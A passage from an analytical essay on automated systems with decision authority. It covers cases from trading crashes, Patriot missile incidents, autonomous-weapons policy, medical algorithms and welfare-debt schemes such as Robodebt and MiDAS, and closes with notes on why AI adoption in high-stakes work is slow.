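| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose programs trade rapidly and hold few contracts for long, start selling what they bought earlier. The price falls about 3 per cent. |
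| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders exchange more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 per cent. |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stops E-Mini trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises. |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling while prices are rising. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

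CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the five-second pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in saying so, but the regulators' staff also concluded that the pause had helped.

Pauses made matters worse for individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that people could check for errors. So many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Firms that went back to trading by hand could follow only a few of their usual shares. Sell orders then met placeholder bids, which dealers post far from the market price because they must always quote a price, and some shares sold for a penny. Unlike an exchange-wide pause, which stops buyers and sellers together, a pause at one firm removes a buyer while others keep selling.

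Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. They did not cancel investors' sales at half the 2:40 price.

It is hard to assign blame for this. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the same market's trading records, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and behaved as they had on the previous three days. Each program did what its owner had built it to do, and the danger came from the combination. But the seller had a safer option. It had made a sale at least as large the previous year, using both manual trading and programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes in May. A person could have controlled the May sale without approving individual orders, by setting the program to stop if the price fell too far.

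### Knight Capital

Knight Capital's failure two years later began with an installation error. Knight handled about 10 per cent of trading in listed American shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight stopped using the program's Power Peg feature in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part that counted completed trades and determined when Power Peg should stop, and it did not test the old code afterwards.

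In July 2012, Knight prepared to join a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's programmers reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, intending to delete the old feature. A technician installed the new code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

On 1 August, customers' orders for the new scheme began arriving before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After trading opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without counting how many it had completed. Senior staff soon noticed a huge position building up in one account, but that account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the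 trades came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The technology staff tried to repair the program while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. In 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million.

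A simple limit would have prevented nearly all of this. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have stopped trading within about a second. If losses had stayed at the same 7 per cent of the position, the mistake would have cost around $140,000. A limit this tight might also have interrupted legitimate trading, but Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group.

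Knight bore most of the loss from its failure, although other traders got worse prices that morning. The case therefore doesn't fit the explanation that organisations neglect oversight because someone else suffers. Knight had also received a warning the previous October, when a desk mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that fault without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders too. Bearing the loss from a failure gives a firm a reason to prevent it, but its managers must first realise that the failure is possible.

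### Circuit breakers and pre-trade checks

After the Flash Crash, regulators left automated trading in place and made it easier to interrupt. American markets already had market-wide circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a large price move, but the crash had not triggered them. In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price changed by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it would stop across the United States for five minutes. Exchanges later added price bands that block trades outside a set range while allowing others to continue.

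Circuit breakers have worked unevenly since then. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Dealers struggled to value the funds without reliable prices for the shares inside them, and some funds sold for far less than their contents were worth. Chinese regulators introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before it halted trading. In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 halted the whole market for 15 minutes on each of four days in March 2020. The index did not fall 13 per cent on any of those days, which would have triggered another halt. But the pandemic was driving the falls, so the episode is little evidence of how well the breakers contain a faulty program.

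A circuit breaker triggered by a stock's price can also miss a firm that is ruining itself across 154 stocks at once. Pre-trade checks address this by testing each order before it leaves the firm. An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 requires every broker with direct market access to block erroneous orders and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset limit. Because the rule covers all these brokers, a careful firm doesn't lose trades to faster rivals that skip the checks altogether.

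The rule had been in force for months when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and found them adequate without considering what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. The rule required the chief executive to certify that Knight's controls complied, but he signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" for complying, and did not notice the difference. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was less than 3 per cent of the trading loss, so the loss was a much stronger warning to other firms.

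Controls partly worked in a later British case. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the bank's controls had blocked $255 billion of it, but a program sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest. Cases like this show that people can limit the damage from decisions made too fast for them to approve, provided the limits are connected to the program and somebody tests them. We can't tell from such cases how often checks fail, because checks that work perfectly rarely become public.

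### Air defence and the Patriot incidents

Armies gave machines authority over some decisions for a similar reason. Suppose a missile is 45 kilometres away and travelling at 1,500 metres a second. It will arrive in 30 seconds, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach it. Air-defence systems can therefore usually run in more than one mode. In one, the computer recommends a target and a person approves each launch. In another, the computer launches unless a person stops it, and the crew has little time to do so.

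The Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, killed three allied airmen in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, the computer at one battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft, got no response and fired, killing both men aboard. On 2 April, another Patriot unit mistook an American Navy F/A-18 for a missile and killed its pilot.

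The Tornado's case shows that formal approval can be a weak safeguard. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and that their battery lacked its normal communications link with headquarters. It also found the computer's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles too broad, and judged that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. These conditions make automation bias likely and leave crews almost no time to overcome it.

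Even when a system is very accurate, many of its alarms will be false if friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose a battery's computer tracks 40,000 friendly flights and 10 hostile missiles during a campaign. It identifies every missile correctly and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile (all figures are invented). Of its 14 alarms, 4 (29 per cent) will be for friendly aircraft. A crew told only that the computer is 99.99 per cent accurate on friendly aircraft would probably trust each alarm far too much.

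Commanders can set limits here too, for example by allowing automatic launches only against objects moving at the speed of a ballistic missile. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second would take three minutes to cover the same 45 kilometres, so a crew would have time to call headquarters or wait for the aircraft's path to change. The limit would have to depend on measured speed and not on the computer's label, because the computer mislabelled the Tornado. Air defence would still lack an important safeguard that financial markets have, because a missile strike can't be reversed the way exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the Flash Crash.

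### Whether rivals' speed forces delegation

Some strategists extend the argument from air defence to war in general. If an enemy's weapons can find a target and fire in seconds, they reason, a force that waits for human approval will lose, so every serious military must eventually delegate the decision. American targeting doctrine now includes a cautious version of this argument. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a warning in a revision approved in April that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

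The argument is much stronger for some decisions than for others. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, but officers planning to bomb a building may have watched it for days, and could often check for another hour without much disadvantage. Attacks on mobile launchers fall in between, because the launcher may drive away. Even if war is getting faster in general, a particular decision may not have become too fast for a person. Faster analysis could even give officers more time to think, if commanders didn't use all the time saved to strike sooner.

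Delegation also creates the danger that two opposing automated forces might escalate by reacting to each other, as the trading programs in 2010 responded to volume they had created themselves. The Chicago exchange could stop both sides of that market for five seconds, but nobody has such authority over two countries at war. Bundy feared a similar escalation from the American missile-defence plan of the 1980s.

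Mutual restraint would avoid this, but it is harder for militaries than for the two lenders, because no regulator can fine them and neither side can easily see what the other is doing. A drone that needs a person's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, since the only difference can be a software setting. A government that doubts its rival's restraint therefore has a reason to build the ability to delegate in advance, even if it would prefer that neither side delegated. Its commanders would not have to use that ability in every role.

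The Pentagon denies that it has gone that far. An official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine also describes keeping a human in the loop as current practice, but it predicts future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. It acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and calls for ethical guidelines without providing them. If people monitored other weapons instead of approving their actions, those weapons would work more like air defences in automatic mode, and people might again be unable to intervene in time.

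### American policy and the UN talks in late 2026

The main American rule on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and reviews of certain weapons by senior officials before development and before use. It does not require a person to approve every strike, so commanders can exercise judgement by choosing where, when and against what to activate a weapon. This is again oversight through limits set beforehand.

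A presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update this policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. That put the deadline in September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favoured updating the existing definitions and noted that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The disagreement matters because a weapon that falls outside the definition may also escape the review.

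The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in the autumn. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December that officials had received near-term deadlines for setting it up. The command could improve training and testing, but it would also give part of the military a permanent interest in acquiring more autonomous weapons.

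International rules are moving more slowly. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, any of which can block a decision. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the 2021 review conference sent the issue back to a group of experts after opposition from Russia, the United States and others. At the next review conference, in November 2026, seven countries including Brazil and Austria proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

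The conference agreed on 21 November to spend two years developing an international instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Human Rights Watch accused the delegates of "pushing the can down the road", according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

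The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. It could allow a Patriot battery that fires automatically at ballistic missiles while banning a drone that hunts soldiers by itself. In October, 163 states backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Supporters could also write a treaty among themselves and press others to join, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did with considerable success. But if the United States, Russia and Israel, which objected in November, stayed out, the treaty would not bind them, and its members might still worry that a rival outside it would fire first.

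## How simple systems with authority have failed in welfare and medicine

Officials and doctors usually have hours or weeks to decide on a benefit or a treatment, so speed is rarely a reason to leave the decision to a machine. Automated systems in welfare and medicine have still done serious harm. Some predicted the wrong thing, some worked badly on data their developers hadn't tested them on, and some made the same mistake with hundreds of thousands of people.

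### A health algorithm that predicted spending

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because these programmes are expensive, hospitals use algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a typical algorithm for selecting patients for a care management programme at a large academic hospital. The algorithm calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims for the previous year. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital referred other patients above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme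 would help.

The hospital wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most, and assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs. The algorithm's developers used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Suppose two women have the same diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. One sees a specialist every month and costs her insurer $12,000 a year. The other lives two bus rides from the nearest clinic, often misses appointments and costs $7,000 (these figures are invented). An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will rank the first woman higher, because the second gets too little care and so costs less. If the cutoff is $10,000, only the first woman will get the nurse.

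Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so equally sick patients received different scores. Across the whole sample, care for Black patients cost slightly more ($8,442 a year against $7,540), but they were much sicker, with 1.9 active chronic illnesses against 1.2. They went to emergency departments more often and had fewer outpatient visits. Healthcare Dive reported that the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients. That figure must compare equally sick patients, since average spending across the whole sample was higher for Black patients.

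Only 17.7 per cent of the patients selected for extra help were Black, a share that would have risen to 46.5 per cent without the disparity. The patients actually in the programme were 18.2 per cent Black, which suggests that doctors' discretion below the automatic cutoff did little to correct the disparity. An auditor who only compared predicted costs with actual costs might have missed the disparity, because cost looked like a good proxy by some measures of accuracy.

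The researchers then trained a new version to target patients' health instead of their insurance claims, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*. The original had overlooked nearly 50,000 chronic illnesses among Black patients, so the same reduction would leave about 8,000. This is strong evidence that the choice of target caused most of the harm, and it makes the case one of the clearest examples of a simple optimiser failing because of its proxy. It does not show whether doctors choosing patients without an algorithm would have been fairer.

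### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a regression model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it, and each chose the score at which the software would alert staff.

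Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

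Those stays included 2,552 cases of sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 patients but missed 1,709 of the cases (67 per cent) and caught only 843. Staff would therefore have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had given prompt antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 without the model's help, so the model flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have speeded up.

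Part of the gap between the two results came from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing records and counted it as starting when a doctor intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

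The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10 a.m. and orders antibiotics, the patient's score rises at 10.20, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2 p.m. A test that uses the formal criteria will credit the model with a warning more than three hours ahead, although it told the doctor nothing she didn't know. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered by leaving out later scores in two steps, using 77,582 stays at the same institution:

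| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9 per cent of all stays, so an alert that came before doctors acted gave them almost no information. Antibiotic orders probably don't explain all of this, because a simple model that didn't use doctors' orders also got worse when it had to predict earlier. Its score fell from 0.60 to 0.51, partly because hospitals know less about a patient at that stage.

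Michigan's results were not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies covering more than 900,000 patients or stays and found an AUC of 0.65, though results varied greatly between sites. Epic had developed the model with data from three healthcare organisations, so buyers elsewhere needed to test it on their own patients.

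Epic disputed the conclusion that the model was of little use. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a spokesperson told Becker's that hospitals using the model in other ways had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44 per cent and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Kamran and colleagues cited another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Both results could be true, because a hospital that sends a nurse to every flagged patient may treat people sooner even if the scores are poor.

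In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses decision trees and which hospitals can adjust to their own records. Several of the Michigan researchers helped to test it at four health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reported AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors suspected sepsis, the new version still achieved 0.80 to 0.90, so Epic seems to have largely fixed the problem of the model predicting sepsis that doctors had already noticed.

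The new version still needs local testing. The University of Michigan had to set its cutoff at 14 to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's cutoff could therefore get far too many alerts or miss most of its cases. Even with the right cutoffs, the four health systems would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

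A model with a good AUC can also produce many false alarms. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the unadjusted second version at three hospitals in the Boston area. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were 6 false alerts for every true one. When they checked the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them, the AUC fell to 0.62 and false alerts rose to 24 for every true one.

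By August 2025, three years after the new version came out, 95 organisations were using it, but more than 100 were still using the original. The original model shows that an ineffective optimiser can spread widely before anyone outside the company tests it properly. It is weaker evidence about the danger of giving such systems authority, because it only sent alerts and a doctor still decided whom to treat.

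### Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch benefits scandal

Some of the worst documented harm comes from systems that did not optimise anything. Robodebt was a scheme introduced in Australia in 2015 to recover money from welfare recipients whom the government believed it had overpaid. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, explains that the scheme covered payments going back to 2010–11 and relied heavily on income averaging. This meant taking a person's income for a period from tax records and assuming they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

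Suppose a warehouse worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then has no work for the other 13 and claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200 (the figures and the benefit rule are invented). She reports her income correctly throughout.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 |
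| Benefit due each fortnight | $600 | $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $200 |
| Benefit paid each fortnight | $600 | $600 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | 13 × $400 = $5,200 |

Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady pay but fails for people who move in and out of work, who are among the most likely to need benefits.

*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a public inquiry, put the illegitimate debts raised under Australia's Robodebt scheme at A$1.73 billion across about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

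People noticed the problem early. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases and that oversight agencies held several inquiries. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement and cancelled all debts based even partly on averaging. Because it cancelled them all, nobody can calculate an exact error rate, and some of the people whose debts were cancelled may have owed something. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface reprinted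 in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Michigan's unemployment agency gave a computer even more authority. From October 2013 to August 2015, a $47 million program called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) decided fraud cases by itself. The University of Michigan (2024) found that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state cut $3 billion of spending between 2009 and 2011. This fits the argument that tight budgets lead to automation, although an agency with such debts would have had a strong reason to pursue fraud by any method.

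Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and that a first state review found 93 per cent of those it examined were wrong. That rate applied to findings no person had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that a larger review later in 2017 covered more than 62,000 penalised people, and that the state reversed about 44,000 of their cases (70 per cent) and refunded $20.8 million. None of these people had appealed, so an official who judged the system by successful appeals would have missed all 44,000 mistakes.

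The agency added heavy penalties to the supposed debts. It took more than $14,000 from the pay of Jason Doss, a worker in suburban Detroit, and then demanded nearly $70,000 more, most of it a penalty, according to Bridge Michigan. Some victims sued for compensation, and after nearly nine years a judge approved a $20 million settlement for just over 3,000 people, Bridge Michigan reported. Many others did not qualify because of when the state had first taken their money, according to Michigan Public (2022).

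In the Netherlands, a harsh repayment rule caused much of the harm. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax authority stopped parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes. A hypothetical parent who received €10,000 and paid €100 too little towards the childcare could owe the full €10,000. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reported that the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

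A Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that officials had breached basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. Officials had been treating mistakes on forms as fraud since 2012, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). Parliament then held a second inquiry into how this could have happened. It found that digital services and budget cuts had left people with less help to fill in forms, while stricter fraud laws punished them more severely for mistakes, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

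Robodebt and MiDAS were fixed-rule systems, so they support the claim about authority and weak oversight but not the one about optimisation. In the Dutch case, the tax authority used a risk-scoring model to help decide which parents to check, but the demand for full repayment came from a rule that people wrote and officials enforced. The medical cases involve real optimisers, but with less authority. The full dumb-optimiser argument depends on both features being present in the same system, and the evidence for that combination is weaker than the evidence for each feature separately.

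### Flight records and child benefit, 2025–26

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, made a similar mistake in 2025. It pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally lose it if they move abroad. Its existing checks did not reliably find people who had left, so it compared its claims with Home Office airline data and, using another fixed rule, looked for parents who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks.

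A 2024 pilot of HMRC's scheme to reduce child benefit fraud saved an estimated £15 million. HMRC began the full scheme in August 2025, but first removed an early check used in the pilot, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* describes how HMRC also at first suspended payments immediately without telling families.

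The airline data included bookings that people had never used. One family didn't fly because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. A mother missed her flight because she was in hospital with sepsis, The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reported. HMRC stopped payments to about 23,800 families. It later found that around 13,700 of these suspensions (58 per cent) were wrong and 9,600 families were ineligible, with 500 cases unresolved, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. An earlier count in The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* put the number of legitimate claimants at almost 15,000, so the exact number is still uncertain.

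HMRC estimated that the scheme saved £14 for every £1 spent, while the government usually expects at least £3, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). At that rate, its estimated savings of £60 million would have cost about £4.3 million. The audit office found that HMRC had not considered the effect on claimants. An agency can therefore report a high return even when it stops payments to more eligible families than ineligible ones.

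HMRC corrected itself much faster than Australia had. It stopped opening new cases in October 2025, two or three months after it started, and changed its procedure before planning to resume. Families still had to make more than 22,500 calls, but the episode is good evidence that a government can interrupt a scheme that saves it money.

### Why shared errors are different

These programs made mistakes that were not independent of each other. Suppose a national office makes a million decisions a year, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong regardless of the others (all figures in this part are invented). The expected number of errors is 1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000. The standard deviation is

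√(1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 140

so the office can expect between about 19,600 and 20,400 errors in almost any year. Now suppose that the decisions all depend on one program, which has a 2 per cent chance of containing a flaw that spoils every one of them. The expected number of errors is still 20,000, but the standard deviation is

1,000,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 140,000

In 49 years out of 50 the office makes no mistakes, and in the other year it makes a million.

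The office can easily prepare for 20,000 errors a year by hiring enough staff to hear 20,000 appeals a year. If it makes a million errors at once, those staff will need 50 years to correct them. An official who looks only at the average error rate will see no difference between the two situations.

Most real flaws affect some people and not others, as income averaging did. If the errors in any two of a million decisions have a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of the number of errors is 140 × √(1 + 999,999*r*). When *r* is only 0.01, this is about 14,000, a hundred times the figure for independent errors.

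Human offices can also share errors. Suppose 1,000 clerks each decide 1,000 cases, and each clerk has a 2 per cent chance of misunderstanding a rule and getting every case wrong. The expected number of errors is 20,000, with a standard deviation of about 4,400, compared with about 140 if errors were independent across cases and 140,000 if a single system with the same chance of failure decided them all. The clerks lose their advantage over the single system if they all follow the same bad manual, which is close to what happened in the Netherlands.

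### Whether people would do better

People also make mistakes and discriminate. The health algorithm was trained on data from a medical system that already spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Dutch tax officials treated dual nationality as suspicious. Doctors in Michigan had not given prompt antibiotics to 183 of the sepsis patients whom Epic's model flagged. Removing the algorithm in any of these cases would have left people's own errors in place, so harm alone does not show that automation made things worse. The comparison is easier with MiDAS, because clerks would almost certainly have had an error rate below its 93 per cent.

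A consistent error can also be easier to find. Suppose a program wrongly assesses everyone with irregular pay, and they make up 5 per cent of claimants. A reviewer who checks 200 random decisions against payslips will probably find about ten wrong ones, all with the same mistake. The chance of finding none is less than 1 in 28,000. It is much harder to audit a thousand clerks who are each slightly unfair in different ways, because one clerk's few bad decisions may look like chance.

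The error may then also be easier to fix. Obermeyer and colleagues greatly reduced the health algorithm's bias by changing its target, whereas nobody can change the habits of thousands of doctors in one step. But this only helps if the organisation wants to fix the error. Australian officials had plenty of evidence against income averaging, yet the scheme continued for almost three years after it became a public controversy.

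Correcting the program also does nothing for the people it has already harmed. A programmer can stop new mistakes with a single change, but staff have to work out who lost money and how much, often from incomplete records. The Dutch government tried to avoid some of this work by promising each family at least €30,000, according to Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021). NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reported that, despite warnings from officials, at least 20,000 parents who were not victims had received this money. If that is correct, the mistaken payments cost at least €600 million.

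## Why adoption in high-stakes work is often slow

Organisations had already adopted Robodebt, MiDAS and Epic's sepsis model, so these cases can't show how many others refused such a system or spent years testing one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, give the most general reason to expect delay in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can and should stay in control of it. They also reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology determines its own future, so they would deny that any particular use of AI is inevitable.

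### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption happens when one person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use grows, and it may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the first three stages with programming. Language models came first, then code editors built on them, then individuals who used AI to make simple apps.

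Delays in the later stages can last decades. Electric power brought factories little extra efficiency for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety sets a further "speed limit" on adoption in consequential tasks. Developers improve a product by watching how it performs in real use, but they can't expand real use until the product is safe enough. The chess program AlphaZero avoided this problem by playing against itself, and became better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because each round could be only somewhat larger than the last.

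The cycle is so slow because fatal crashes are rare, and it takes a lot of driving to measure how often they happen. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles (the figures here are invented). If a company's cars were exactly as dangerous, their chance of driving *N* million miles without a fatal crash would be e^(−*N*/100), which falls to 5 per cent when *N* is 300. The company would therefore need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be reasonably confident that its cars were safer than human drivers. A hundred test cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 60 years to drive that far. Four thousand cars would take 18 months, but the company would have to put them all on public roads before it knew whether they were safe.

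### Driverless cars in late 2026

*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, pointed out that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, still didn't offer rides on freeways after about 20 years of development. It started doing so later in 2025. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reported that Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and that it had expanded from a couple of markets to 15. In December it began letting teenagers ride alone in six more cities.

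This growth has been expensive. According to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Few organisations could afford such losses, which make it hard to describe Waymo's product as too cheap to refuse.

Waymo also still pays people to help its cars. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses filings with the state's utilities regulator to count 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, or about 4 for every 100 rides. Stops per mile had not fallen since the previous quarter. Nearly half the miles had no passenger, so Waymo was paying for much of this help on journeys that earned nothing.

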